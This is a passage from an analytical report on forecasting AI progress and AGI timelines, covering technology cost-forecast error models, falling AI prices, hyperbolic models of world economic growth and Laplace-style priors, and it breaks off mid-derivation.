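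Because these forecasts overlap, Farmer and Lafond simulated thousands of datasets with the same number and length of records, made the same forecasts on each, and checked whether the real errors looked like the simulated ones.

The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as they should have been. Farmer and Lafond attribute the excess to correlation between the shocks in neighbouring years, and extend the model to

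yₜ − yₜ₋₁ = μ + vₜ + θvₜ₋₁

Each shock v now has its full effect in one year and a further effect, scaled by θ, in the next. Part of the correlation between successive changes may arise because many of the cost records are yearly averages, and averaging a random walk introduces such a correlation.

Over a long horizon, almost every future shock counts 1 + θ times, so it contributes (1 + θ)² times the variance of v. The variance of a single year's change is only 1 + θ² times that of v. Correlation therefore multiplies the error variance by about (1 + θ)²/(1 + θ²). The full formula, where σ is still the standard deviation of the yearly changes, is

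variance of the error = σ²/(1 + θ²) × [−2θ + (1 + 2(m − 1)θ/m + θ²)(τ + τ²/m)]

This formula reduces to the simpler one when θ = 0. Farmer and Lafond chose θ = 0.63 to match the hindcasts, which nearly doubles the variance. For the transistor, the typical ten-year error rises from a factor of 2.4 to a factor of 3.2 when the forecast uses the full record, and from 3.7 to 5.5 when it uses five yearly changes.

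They then divided each error by its predicted size and pooled the results for all technologies and horizons. The pooled errors closely followed a single Student distribution. Simulated data deviated more from that distribution than the real data did in 16 to 21 per cent of cases, depending on the measure, so a mismatch this large would often arise by chance. The version with independent shocks failed the same test badly.

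This is good evidence that past records can show how wrong a cost forecast is likely to be, but it is weaker than it looks because Farmer and Lafond fitted θ to the same errors they used to test the distribution. The individual records give an average θ of only about 0.25, which the test rejected. The higher value may compensate for something else, such as occasional changes in a technology's drift. Farmer and Lafond think that a single θ for every technology is probably wrong. At horizons beyond 11 years, costs tended to fall somewhat more slowly than forecast, although few records are long enough to test this.

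The choice of technologies is another problem. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 but dropped 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement over their full records, including nuclear electricity, whose cost rose, and crude oil. A forecaster in 1970 could not have known which technologies to drop. The hindcasts therefore measure how predictable progress is among technologies that turned out to improve. Lafond and colleagues add that the records come from published studies of experience curves and probably have a strong sample bias.

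### Fast and slow improvers

Technologies that improved faster also had more volatile costs. In Farmer and Lafond's data, volatility was roughly 0.02 + 0.76 × |μ|, where |μ| is the rate of improvement, and this line accounted for 87 per cent of the variation. They knew of no reason to expect this relationship, but suggested that fast improvement may amplify fluctuations, or that investors in technology face a trade-off between risk and return.

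| Technology | Years of data | Drift | Volatility | Median change in cost over ten years | Volatility ÷ rate of improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNA sequencing | 13 | −0.84 | 0.83 | 4,400-fold fall | 1.0 |
| Hard disk drives | 20 | −0.58 | 0.32 | 330-fold fall | 0.6 |
| Transistors | 38 | −0.50 | 0.24 | 148-fold fall | 0.5 |
| Solar modules | 34 | −0.10 | 0.15 | 2.7-fold fall | 1.5 |
| Primary aluminium | 40 | −0.02 | 0.08 | 1.2-fold fall | 4.0 |
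| Nuclear electricity (dropped) | 20 | +0.13 | 0.22 | 3.7-fold rise | – |

To forecast a date, we convert an error in the logarithm of cost into an error in time by dividing it by the drift, so the accuracy of the date depends on the ratio in the last column. With correlated shocks and the full record, the error in a ten-year forecast is about 2.3 years of progress for transistors and 7.3 years for solar modules. On Farmer and Lafond's fitted line, the ratio falls as improvement gets faster. It is therefore easier to predict when fast-improving technologies will reach a given cost, even though their costs at a given date are harder to predict. This is encouraging for forecasts of AI.

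### Does knowing production help?

Lafond and colleagues turned Wright's law into a random walk in the same way, for 51 of the 53 technologies. They left out DNA sequencing, which had no production data, and electric ranges, whose production had not grown. Their model is

yₜ − yₜ₋₁ = ω(xₜ − xₜ₋₁) + ηₜ

and if the shocks η are independent with variance σ², the variance of the error is

σ² × [τ + (total future growth in x)² / (sum of squared yearly growth in x so far)]

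If x grows by r every year, the fraction is (rτ)²/(mr²) = τ²/m, the same as for Moore's law. Wright's law has an advantage only if production has grown unevenly in the past, because uneven growth makes it easier to estimate how costs respond to experience. But cumulative production usually grows smoothly, since each year's output is added to a large existing total. For polystyrene, the standard deviation of yearly growth was 0.36 for production and 0.15 for cumulative production.

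Lafond and colleagues compared Wright's law and Moore's law using hindcasts. For Wright's law, they used the actual later production figures, which a real forecaster would not have, and its forecasts were still only slightly better than those from Moore's law.

Wright's law and Moore's law can imply very different future costs when purchases or investment change. If experience causes costs to fall, a government can make a technology cheaper sooner by buying more of it, and a slump in investment will delay progress. Under Moore's law, the cost falls at the same rate regardless. The correlation between cost and production does not establish that experience lowers costs, because lower prices also lead people to buy more. A forecaster who applied Wright's law to AI would need a measure of cumulative production and a forecast of its growth.

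### The falling price of AI

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), a study for the research group Epoch AI, tracked the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill such as chess. The cost of a given score fell by about 47 per cent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. This is a drift of −2.6 a year, about five times that of the transistor and three times that of DNA sequencing, the fastest-improving technology in Farmer and Lafond's data.

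In January 2025, an OpenAI model could score 75 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science, for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, another OpenAI model matched that score for 0.04 cents a question. This 725-fold fall in price is far larger than the fall of about 47-fold that the typical rate of 13-fold a year would give over 18 months.

Estimates of how fast AI prices fall depend heavily on what is measured. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the price of a given level of benchmark performance falls 5- to 10-fold a year, and cites earlier estimates ranging from about 3-fold to 1,000-fold. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) uses a regression that holds capability, speed and other model features constant, and its price index falls by 71 per cent a year. The prices of model versions already on sale hardly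 fall, and buyers gain mainly by switching to new ones.

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) estimated that the quality-adjusted price per token (the fragment of text by which companies bill for AI) roughly halved each year (a fall of 0.73 log points). The price per completed task stopped falling because reasoning models increased token use faster than token prices fell.

| Estimate | What falls | Fall per year | Drift |
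|---|---|---|---|
| Roodman and Bye | Lowest cost of reaching a given benchmark score | 13-fold | −2.6 |
| *The Price of Progress* | Price of a given benchmark level | 5- to 10-fold | −1.6 to −2.3 |
| *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* | List price per token, with capability and other features held constant | 3.4-fold | −1.2 |
| Zhu | Posted price per token, adjusted for quality | 2.1-fold | −0.7 |

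Over three years, prices would fall about 9-fold at the lowest rate in the table and about 2,200-fold at the highest. Some of the gap arises because Roodman and Bye follow the cheapest model at every date, which most buyers do not do. None of these series directly measures a company's cost of running its models. In a comment on Roodman and Bye's article, Nils Lehr pointed out that investors' money allows AI companies to sell at a loss.

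Hardware accounts for only a small part of the decline. Epoch AI (2026) estimates that the performance of AI chips per dollar has grown by 49 per cent (0.40 log points) a year since 2023. If companies pass this gain on to customers in full, it explains about a sixth of Roodman and Bye's rate. The long record of computer hardware is therefore little help in explaining most of the decline, which has to come from better algorithms, smaller models and competition.

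The random-walk model also fits these prices poorly because it assumes a constant drift. Roodman and Bye found that the cost of a newly reached score falls 75-fold a year at first but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest that companies can charge a premium for a new level of performance until competitors catch up. A forecaster who extrapolated the early rate would badly overestimate how fast prices fall later.

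The record is also short. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman 2026), the full report on the estimate, gives the 13-fold rate for the period since 2023. With three yearly changes, Farmer and Lafond's expected squared error is infinite. Quarterly prices would help estimate the volatility, but the estimate of the drift would still depend only on the first and last prices.

If we forecast five years ahead despite all this, the median is a 370,000-fold fall. Extending Farmer and Lafond's fitted line to AI's rate of improvement gives a volatility of about 2.0 and a typical error of a factor of 1,300. They also fitted a curve to the logarithms of drift and volatility, which matches their data nearly as well and gives AI a volatility of 1.0 and a typical error of a factor of 38. Both error estimates assume independent shocks, and correlation would raise them.

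### S-curves

Exponential improvement can't continue for ever, and some forecasters fit S-curves, which rise slowly, then quickly, then level off. Jin, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?*, modelled the history of AI as a sum of several such curves, one for each wave of research. The formula for a single wave is

L(t) = a / (1 + e^(−(t − M)/w))

where a is the ceiling, M is the year of fastest growth and w sets how gradual the rise is.

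Jin and colleagues fitted three waves to the cumulative number of well-known AI systems from 1950 to 2023. The waves have midpoints of 1957, 1993 and 2024, and ceilings of 15, 63 and 1,665 systems. A similar curve, fitted to AI papers posted online between 2008 and 2023, also rises fastest around 2024. They conclude that the present wave will fade between 2035 and 2040 without a theoretical breakthrough, and that a "technological singularity", in which AI comprehensively surpasses people and transforms society, is unlikely soon.

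The data do not support such a strong conclusion. A count of systems or papers measures how much researchers produce, and AI could become much more capable while the number of notable systems levels off. The ceiling is also hard to estimate, because the data end in 2023, just before the supposed midpoint. An S-curve is almost indistinguishable from an exponential well before its midpoint. Doubling the ceiling and moving the midpoint three years later (w × ln 2) leaves the early part of the curve nearly unchanged.

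Jin and colleagues also fitted separate curves to systems from universities, from industry and from collaborations between them, and the results give another reason for doubt. The three ceilings add up to 1,192, well below the 1,665 for all systems, and all three midpoints are earlier than the overall one. Systems from other sources might account for some of the difference.

Jin and colleagues show that their model fits the past better than an exponential does, as expected of a curve with so many adjustable parameters, but they did not run hindcasts. Their 95 per cent intervals cover only uncertainty about the average path, assuming the S-curve model is right, so they leave out future shocks and structural uncertainty. The condition about breakthroughs matters most, because new waves in their model began before old ones had ended, and the model does not give the probability of a fourth wave.

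### From a cost to a date

A cost forecast can be turned into a date forecast by setting a cost threshold. Farmer and Lafond gave the example of solar modules competing with a technology that costs a third as much and is not getting cheaper on average. If the log of solar's cost drifts by −0.10 a year, solar has even odds of being cheaper after ln 3 ÷ 0.10, or about 11 years. This calculation is possible because solar modules already exist and both technologies have a price.

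Some definitions of AGI include a price. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel, for example, requires a system that costs no more than five times as much as human labour. Suppose the first system with the necessary abilities costs 500 times as much as human labour. Its cost would have to fall 100-fold to qualify, which would take 1.8 years at Roodman and Bye's rate and 6.3 years at Zhu's.

Roodman and Bye's curve for a given score begins when a model first reaches that score, so it does not show how long reaching it took. To forecast when AI will gain an ability it does not yet have, modellers need something they can measure beforehand, such as training computation or the length of the tasks that AI can complete, and a reason to think that a particular level of it would be enough.

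## Twelve thousand years of world output

Few records of technology costs go back more than 40 years, but scholars have estimated the world's population and economic output back to the Stone Age. Their estimates show that growth has sped up. Several researchers have fitted equations to this acceleration, and output becomes infinite within decades in some of these equations. Nobody takes the infinity literally, but an enormous rise in output would need a cause, and AI is the leading candidate.

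### The doomsday equation

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot of the University of Illinois published a formula for world population. They had collected 24 estimates, from the time of Christ to 1958, and found a curve that typically came within 7 per cent of them:

N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

Here t is the year. As t approaches 2026.87, the denominator shrinks to zero and the predicted population becomes infinite. They gave the date as Friday, 13 November 2026. According to TIME's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D*, von Foerster didn't really believe this and wanted a striking illustration. The date has now passed, and a little over eight billion people are alive.

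The three researchers also calculated that Charlemagne, using the evidence of his own time, could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, and Napoleon to within 30. The formula continued to fit well for decades after they published it. It gives 3.6 billion people for 1975 and 4.7 billion for 1987, when the actual numbers were 4.1 and 5.0 billion. Umpleby's list of later checks includes a 1987 article headed "Still Ahead of Schedule", and *End of the world in 2026?* dates the population's divergence from the formula to around 2000. For 2019 the formula gives 23 billion, three times the actual population.

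The population growth rate had begun to fall much earlier. According to *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020), it peaked at 2.1 per cent a year in 1968 and has since halved. Population stayed close to the curve for another quarter of a century because a change in the growth rate takes a long time to noticeably affect the total. Anyone who checked only population size would have kept trusting the formula long after its central assumption had failed.

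### Why the curve reaches infinity

The assumption is that a larger population grows faster. In general form,

dy/dt = s·y^(1+B)

where y is population or output, and s and B are constants. Dividing both sides by y shows that the growth rate is s·y^B. If B is zero, the growth rate is constant and growth is exponential. If B is positive, the growth rate rises with size, which is hyperbolic growth. The doomsday curve corresponds to a B of about 1.01.

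To see why y reaches infinity, consider x = y^(−B), which shrinks as y grows. By the chain rule,

dx/dt = −B·y^(−B−1) × s·y^(1+B) = −Bs

so x falls in a straight line and hits zero after x/(Bs) years. When x is zero, y is infinite. Since the present growth rate g is s·y^B, the wait is

time to explosion = 1 / (B × g)

If B is 1 and growth is now 2 per cent a year, the explosion is 50 years away. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before (25 years, then 12.5, then about 6), so infinitely many doublings fit into the 50 years.

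Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot argued that a larger population copes better with its environment because people can communicate and cooperate. The economist Michael Kremer gave a more precise reason in 1993. He assumed that everyone has the same small chance of a useful idea, so technology grows at a rate proportional to population. He also assumed that better technology mainly feeds more people and leaves each of them near subsistence, as it did for most of history. Population then grows in step with technology, at a rate proportional to its own size, so B is 1. Kremer tested this on population estimates going back a million years. One regression gave B = 1.03 and another, on data up to 1960, gave 1.22.

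The same thing can happen in an economy where people invest output in several inputs. Roodman imagines one that starts with one unit each of technology, labour and capital and produces one unit of output. Over a generation, investment doubles every input. Doubling labour and capital doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to 4. There is now four times as much to invest, so each input grows by 4 units instead of 1, from 2 to 6. Output rises to 6 × 6 = 36, a 9-fold increase after the earlier 4-fold one. Growth accelerates because everyone can use the same technology at once.

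### Hanson's growth modes

History may instead consist of a few long periods of exponential growth, each much faster than the one before. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, fitted this idea to estimates of world output over two million years. The preferred version combines an old mode x with a new mode y as

(x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

If a is 1, this is the sum of the two. A large value of a makes the economy switch abruptly to whichever mode is bigger, and a value near zero makes the transition very gradual. The fitted value was 2.4 for the change from hunting to farming and 0.094 for the change from farming to industry. Hanson interprets this to mean that farming competed with hunting for land and labour, while industry and farming helped each other.

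| Growth mode | Doubling time | When it became dominant | Speed-up over the previous mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brain size | 34 million years | 550 million BCE | – |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BCE | about 150-fold |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BCE | about 250-fold |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 CE | about 140-fold |

If the next mode brings a speed-up like one of these three, the economy will double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. In the abstract of a later version of his paper, Hanson writes only that the doubling time might be "measured in days, not years".

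The timing is less certain. If industry expands the economy by as much as an earlier mode did before a faster one replaced it, the transition would come in 1976 based on farming, 1996 based on hunting, or 2072 based on brain size. The first two dates had already passed when Hanson wrote. A different way of measuring the expansion gives 2067, 2075 and 2120. Hanson concludes that a transition is likely within a century, if faster growth is possible at all. This forecast is based on two economic transitions and a biological trend that doesn't measure output.

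Hanson's curves fit the past better than a hyperbola, with an average error of 1.7 per cent against 10 per cent, but they have more adjustable constants. When Hanson refitted the models to data up to 1900, a plain sum of four exponentials predicted a 35-fold rise in output during the twentieth century, compared with a 37-fold rise in the data. The preferred version predicted only a 22-fold rise and put the midpoint of the industrial transition in 2060 instead of 2020.

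The preferred version has also predicted growth poorly since. At the midpoint of a transition, the model's growth rate is the average of the two modes' rates, about 5.5 per cent a year. Actual growth from 2000 to 2019 averaged 3.7 per cent. Hanson's data include an allowance for better and more varied goods that adds roughly 0.7 points a year, but adding this to actual growth still gives only about 4.4 per cent.

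### Roodman's random history

David Roodman kept the single accelerating curve and added chance. The full model is in Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*. Its variable Y is gross world product (GWP), the total economic output of the world in a year, in billions of 1990 dollars:

dY = (s·Y^(1+B) + δY) dt + σ√(Y·Y^(1+B)) dW

The term s·Y^(1+B) represents the reinvestment of output in people, equipment and ideas, where B is the scale effect, as before. The term δY is a steady loss through depreciation if δ is negative, or a steady gain if it is positive. The last term adds random shocks, where W is again Brownian motion and σ sets the size of the shocks.

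In this model, a shock that lowers output, such as an epidemic, also lowers the growth rate and so delays all later growth. Kremer's regressions left this out and added a separate error to the growth in each period. When Roodman simulated histories with a known B and estimated it by both methods, the regression estimates were nearly three times as widely spread.

The strange-looking form of the shock term makes the equation solvable. Let X = Y^(−B), the same substitution as before. The rules of stochastic calculus then give

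dX = (bX + c) dt + √(2aX) dW

with a = σ²B²/2, b = −Bδ and c = −Bs + σ²B(B + 1)/2. Without shocks or depreciation, c is just the −Bs of the straight line. The extra term appears because a shock that lowers output raises X by more than an equal shock in the other direction lowers it. Randomness therefore slows the average fall of X towards zero.

The mathematician William Feller studied this equation in 1951, and economists use it to model interest rates. Its solution is an exact probability distribution for output at any later date, given output now. Roodman could therefore calculate how probable each observation was, given the one before it, whether the two were 5,000 years apart or nine. The maximum-likelihood estimates are the values of s, B, δ and σ that make the whole record most probable.

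The record starts in 10,000 BCE, when four million people produced $400 each, or $1.6 billion in total, and ends in 2019 with output of $73.6 trillion. The table shows average growth between some of the dates in the record. The last column shows the growth rates that the fitted equation gives, without shocks, at the start and end of each period.

| Period | Actual growth per year | Doubling time | Equation's growth rate |
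|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000–5000 BCE | 0.005% | 15,000 years | 0.02% throughout |
| 5000–1000 BCE | 0.06% | 1,200 years | 0.02% to 0.08% |
| 1000 BCE–1 CE | 0.13% | 550 years | 0.08% to 0.16% |
| 1–1000 | 0.04% | 1,600 years | 0.16% to 0.20% |
| 1000–1700 | 0.17% | 410 years | 0.20% to 0.40% |
| 1700–1820 | 0.5% | 130 years | 0.4% to 0.6% |
| 1820–1913 | 1.4% | 49 years | 0.6% to 1.2% |
| 1913–1950 | 1.8% | 39 years | 1.2% to 1.7% |
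| 1950–1970 | 4.8% | 15 years | 1.7% to 2.8% |
| 1970–2000 | 3.3% | 21 years | 2.8% to 4.9% |
| 2000–2019 | 3.7% | 19 years | 4.9% to 7.1% |

The equation captures the overall rise of more than 700-fold. It misses the slow first millennium CE and the post-war boom, and after 2000 its growth rate keeps climbing while the actual rate does not.

### An explosion in 2047

The estimate of B is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, so each doubling of output raises the growth rate by about 47 per cent. Roodman also tested the hypothesis that growth has been exponential all along and rejected it decisively. That test isn't very demanding, since a constant growth rate for 12,000 years was never plausible, and it does not compare the equation with a sequence of growth modes like Hanson's.

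Starting from the 2019 level of output, the median year of explosion is 2047. We can roughly reproduce this by hand. In 2019 X was 73,640^(−0.552), or 0.00206, and c is −0.000072 a year, so X should reach zero in about 28 years.

Roodman gives a 95 per cent range of 16 years either side of 2047. This is twice the standard error of the median, so it covers uncertainty about the model's parameters but not future shocks. With every parameter fixed at its best estimate, the solution implies that 95 per cent of simulated explosions would fall between about 2038 and 2062. Combining both sources of uncertainty widens the range to roughly 20 years either side, which still excludes uncertainty about the model's structure.

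Under the fitted equation, the chance that output never explodes is about 10^−69. The chance is so small because, in the equation, depreciation outweighs reinvestment only when output is below $69 million a year, about what 170,000 people would produce at subsistence. To avoid exploding, the economy would have to shrink about a million-fold through bad luck. This figure assumes the equation is correct, and the chance that the equation is wrong is far greater.

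The date depends a good deal on which data are used. Roodman mildly prefers to start in 10,000 BCE, well after the evolution of language, and to use only one observation per decade after 1950, because yearly figures may contain booms and slumps that reverse themselves, which the equation can't represent.

| Data in the fit | B | Median year of explosion |
|---|---|---|
| From 10,000 BCE, one per decade after 1950 (preferred) | 0.55 | 2047 |
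| From 10,000 BCE, yearly after 1950 | 0.43 | 2073 |
| From 1 million BCE, one per decade after 1950 | 0.63 | 2041 |
| From 1 million BCE, yearly after 1950 | 0.52 | 2060 |
| Preferred, with early output revised down | 0.49 | 2050 |
| Preferred, with early output revised up | 0.62 | 2043 |
| Preferred, ending in 2000 | 0.60 | 2031 |
| World population instead of output | 0.56 | 2175 |

### Hindcasts

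Roodman reports that actual world output since 10,000 BCE stays mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulated histories. This is weak evidence that the equation is right, because the simulated histories vary enormously. In a set of 20, output exploded by 3000 BCE in one and had still not exploded by 5000 CE in others. The evidence is weaker still because Roodman fitted the equation to the same historical output.

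The hindcasts are a harder test of the model. Output in 1820 fell on the 95th percentile of Roodman's forecast from data up to 1700. Output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th percentile, even though the data behind those forecasts included some of the industrial revolution. If the model were right, three particular observations in a row would have only a one-in-a-thousand chance of all landing above the 90th percentile.

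Growth since 1960 has been lower than the model predicted, most clearly in the four observations from 1990 onwards. (The equation's rates for 1950 to 1970 in the earlier table are too low, but they come from a fit that includes the later slowdown.) The model requires its errors to be independent, and a run of high results followed by a run of low ones means that they are not. Even in the preferred fit to the whole record, a test for such runs gives a p-value of 0.007.

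The shock term probably makes the recent misses look less serious than they are. The term has to grow with B, so the fitted equation implies random shocks of about 0.5 per cent a year in 10,000 BCE and 10 per cent a year today. In Roodman's data, yearly growth between 1950 and 2019 never went below −1 per cent or much above 7 per cent. Under a model with realistic modern volatility, several decades of 3 per cent growth would be much harder to attribute to chance.

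The model's median date for the explosion is 2031 when it is fitted to data through 2000, and 2047 when it is fitted to data through 2019. The forecast wait fell only from 31 years to 28, although 19 years had passed between the two cutoffs.

### The 7 per cent problem

The date keeps receding because the equation calculates growth from the size of the economy and takes no direct account of how fast the economy has recently been growing. For 2020 it gives about 7 per cent. Actual growth in 2019 was 2.9 per cent. The formula for the time to explosion shows how much this matters:

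1 / (0.55 × 0.07) = 26 years

1 / (0.55 × 0.03) = 61 years

The first answer puts the explosion in about 2045, close to Roodman's median. The second puts it around 2080.

Tom Davidson, who worked with Roodman at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, made a similar correction to the full model. He asked when yearly growth would first reach 30 per cent, a more sensible milestone than infinite output. Roodman's model gives a median of 2043. When Davidson forced growth in 2020 down to 3.5 per cent, roughly the recent world average, the median moved to about 2075. With 2 per cent, typical of the richest countries, it moved to 2110 or later.

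The delay is so long because, in a hyperbolic model, each doubling of the growth rate takes longer than the next. Going from 2 to 7 per cent takes about as many doublings as going from 7 to 24 per cent, so the first rise takes longer than the second. In Roodman's equation, the first rise has already happened.

Davidson's adjusted versions use the same equation and nearly the same data as the original, but they move the forecast by 30 to 70 years. He did not claim that they were better models. Growth may have been unusually slow lately, in which case the adjusted versions overcorrect.

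### Ancient data

Early world output was never measured, so Roodman takes populations from a historical atlas and assumes an income of $400 per person in 10,000 BCE. The series has separate income estimates for only two dates before 1500, 1 CE and 1000 CE, and he fills the gaps by assuming that income rose and fell with population. The early part of the series is therefore mostly a record of population.

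To test the effect of errors, Roodman multiplied the oldest figures by about 2.7 in one test and divided them by about 2.7 in another, with smaller changes to later figures. The median moved by only three or four years. Errors that all go in one direction seem to matter little, because the forecast depends mostly on the well-measured recent level of output. Errors that change the shape of the curve could matter more, since a different reconstruction of early incomes moved the median for data ending in 2000 from 2031 to 2022.

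A more basic doubt is whether growth sped up at all before the industrial era. In the discussion of *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, Ben Garfinkel described a regression on population up to 1700. It put B roughly between −0.2 and 0.5, which is compatible with plain exponential growth. The top of that range is just below 0.56, Roodman's estimate for population up to 2019.

Another participant objected that a constant growth rate before 1700 doesn't fit the output totals. Output grew about fivefold between 1 CE and 1700. At that rate, it would have grown 13,000-fold between 10,000 BCE and 1 CE, but Roodman's figures show a 49-fold rise. However, the argument relies heavily on the estimate for 1 CE. If output only doubled between then and 1500, the same calculation gives a 100-fold rise before 1 CE, which is not far from Roodman's figure.

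Roodman replied that Garfinkel had mostly argued against a B of exactly 1, while any B above zero leads to an explosion. This is correct, but at a given growth rate, halving B doubles the time until the explosion.

### One equation for every era

Garfinkel also doubted that a single equation could describe foraging, farming and industrial societies. Farming societies could accumulate tools and animals as nomads could not. Industrial societies added fossil fuels, mass education and organised research. If growth jumped because of such changes, a smooth curve fitted through the jumps is little help in predicting when another will come.

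Roodman largely accepts that growth may have accelerated in episodes. He used the hindcasts partly to test whether the industrial revolution could be ordinary noise around a smooth trend, and found that it could not. But he points out that episodic acceleration could still lead to extreme growth. Hanson's modes are episodes, and they imply an economy that doubles in weeks. If each further mode arrived sooner and grew faster than the last, the sequence would also approach a singularity.

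In a 2021 Open Philanthropy report on explosive growth, Davidson makes a weaker claim that is easier to defend. Growth has risen greatly over the long run, and its rough constancy since 1900 can't rule out another rise, even if we don't trust any detailed explanation of either pattern. This supports some probability of explosive growth without supporting any particular date.

### Falling fertility

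Economists usually expect growth to settle at a constant rate. Roodman argues that the standard models reach this result only because they assume it. In Robert Solow's 1950s model, technology and labour grow at fixed rates regardless of output. If output can be invested in technology and labour as well as capital, the economy generally explodes or decays instead of settling at a constant growth rate.

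Davidson thinks this gives the explosive model too much credit. Semi-endogenous growth models explain steady growth without simply assuming it. New ideas get harder to find as technology improves, so constant progress needs a growing number of researchers. The number of researchers has grown roughly exponentially, so technology has improved at a roughly constant rate. The same models predict that growth will slow if world population levels off.

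The disagreement is mainly about population growth. In Roodman's model with several inputs, more output leads to more people, who produce more ideas and then more output. This described the world fairly well until about 1880. Since then, people in rich countries have had fewer children as their incomes rose, which breaks the link between more output and more people. Worldwide, the average number of births per woman fell from about 5 in the early 1950s to 2.5 in the late 2010s.

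Roodman reasonably objects to the theory that population growth sustains economic growth. In the United States, population growth fell from 2.9 per cent a year in the 1820s to 0.7 per cent in the 2010s, yet output per person kept growing at about the same pace. A defender of the theory could answer that Americans use ideas from everywhere and that a rising share of workers do research. Neither trend can continue for ever, so this defence implies that growth will eventually slow.

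Roodman also allows for ideas becoming harder to find. In his illustrative economy with several inputs, growth still tends to explode even if research becomes harder several times faster than recent American data suggest. But that economy assumes that more output leads to more people. Without this feedback, explosive growth requires much more favourable assumptions about research, which Davidson argues are hard to reconcile with the steady growth of the past century.

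### Reading the infinity

Output can't become infinite, because innovations take time to spread and the energy available on Earth is limited. Roodman takes the infinity as a sign that the equation stops being accurate at some point, although growth could become extremely fast before then.

Output could also fall. Roodman added natural resources to a simulated economy, with sunlight slowly renewing them and production using them up. Output took off, then collapsed almost to zero when the resources ran out. People might change their behaviour in time to prevent this, but the simulation doesn't include that possibility. Roodman concludes that the human economy is less stable than its recent growth suggests, and that the range of credible futures is wide.

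Because of that range, the average of all possible future outputs under the stochastic model is infinite, so a forecaster who gives the model even a 1 per cent chance of being right also gets an infinite average. Probabilities are still meaningful. For example, someone who gives the model a 20 per cent chance of being right, and otherwise expects ordinary growth, should put the chance of an explosion by 2047 at 10 per cent. That figure depends more on the choice of 20 per cent than on anything in the equation.

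### An explosion of output is not AGI

None of the variables in Roodman's equation measures AI. Roodman calls AI "the most plausible channel" for another economic explosion, but that is his judgement about the present and was not used to fit the model. The equation would also give 2047 for a world that had never built a computer, if that world's output had followed the same path.

If the record pointed to explosive growth around the middle of the century, and only AGI could cause it, the chance of an explosion by any given year would only be a lower limit on the chance of AGI by that year, since AGI would have to come first. AGI could arrive well before the explosion if companies were slow to adopt it, or without an explosion if energy or regulation held growth back.

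Davidson's strongest objection is that this reasoning is circular. More output no longer leads to more people, so the loop that drove past acceleration has stopped. AGI could restart it in another form, because companies can spend extra output on more computers and run more AI researchers on them. The equation assumes that the loop is already working, so we cannot use it to forecast when AGI will restart it. We also cannot use it to forecast how fast the new loop would run, because its constants describe how quickly human populations turned food into people and people into ideas, while companies can copy an AI in minutes. Simulations of AI research use similar growth equations, but with constants for software and computing power.

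## Reference classes and the years without AGI

A forecaster can also ignore growth and ask how long people have taken to reach similar goals. A group of similar past cases is called a reference class. In *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021), Davidson combines reference classes with the fact that researchers have tried for decades to build AGI and have not succeeded.

Davidson imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, when a workshop at Dartmouth College launched AI as a research field. Each year this person learns how much effort has gone into AI research and that AGI has not arrived, but learns nothing about what AI can do. The milestone is AGI that costs no more than a human for the same work. Davidson treats each year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, so each failure is evidence that the chance is low.

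### Laplace's rule of succession

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace studied the same problem by asking how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow if all we know is that it has risen every day so far. According to the philosopher of science John Norton, Laplace counted 5,000 years of sunrises and put the odds that the sun would rise again at about 1.8 million to one in favor.

For AGI, let q be the unknown chance of success in one trial. Laplace's rule starts with a uniform prior, in which every value of q from 0 to 1 is equally likely. For a given q, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − q)ⁿ, and averaging this over all values of q gives 1/(n + 1). The chance of n + 1 failures in a row is 1/(n + 2). Dividing the second figure by the first gives the chance that the next trial fails after n failures, (n + 1)/(n + 2). The chance that it succeeds is therefore

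1 / (n + 2)

Davidson counted 64 failed years to the end of 2020. The rule then gives a 1-in-66 chance of AGI in 2021 and a 20 per cent chance by the end of 2036. If AGI has not arrived by the end of 2026, the count will be 70, and the rule will give a 12 per cent chance of AGI in the following ten years.

These figures are too high because the uniform prior is far too optimistic. It gave AGI a 50 per cent chance of arriving in the first year of research and 91 per cent in the first ten. People already knew in 1956 that ambitious research projects rarely succeed in their first year, but the rule leaves this out and lowers the probability only as years pass without success. *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession*, a later post by Davidson, points out that the rule would also have given nuclear war a 50 per cent chance in 1950, the first year after two countries had nuclear weapons.

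The answer also depends on the unit of time used as a trial. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, give the example of a region that has had no earthquakes for a decade. Laplace's rule puts the chance of an earthquake in the next decade at 33 per cent if a trial is a decade, but 48 per cent if it is a year. They propose a version of the rule that does not depend on the unit, in which the chance of an event within the next t years, after T years without one, is t/(T + t).

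For AGI this gives 12.5 per cent over the next ten years, compared with 12.3 per cent when counting by years, so the choice of unit hardly matters after 70 years without AGI. Sevilla and Erdil warn that their version is still as optimistic as Laplace's, and say that a more informative prior is better when success is likely to take a long time.

### A lower starting chance

Davidson's main change is to replace the 50 per cent chance in the first year with a much smaller number, the first-trial probability p. The uniform prior becomes a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for an unknown probability. In the simplest case, its density is

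b(1 − q)^(b − 1), with b = 1/p − 1

The average value of q is then p. If p is 1/2, b is 1 and the curve is flat, as in Laplace's rule. If p is small, most of the probability is at low values of q.

Averaging (1 − q)ⁿ over this curve gives b/(b + n) for the chance of n failures in a row. The chance of n + m failures is b/(b + n + m). Dividing again, the chance that the next m trials all fail after n failures is (b + n)/(b + n + m). The chance of at least one success is therefore

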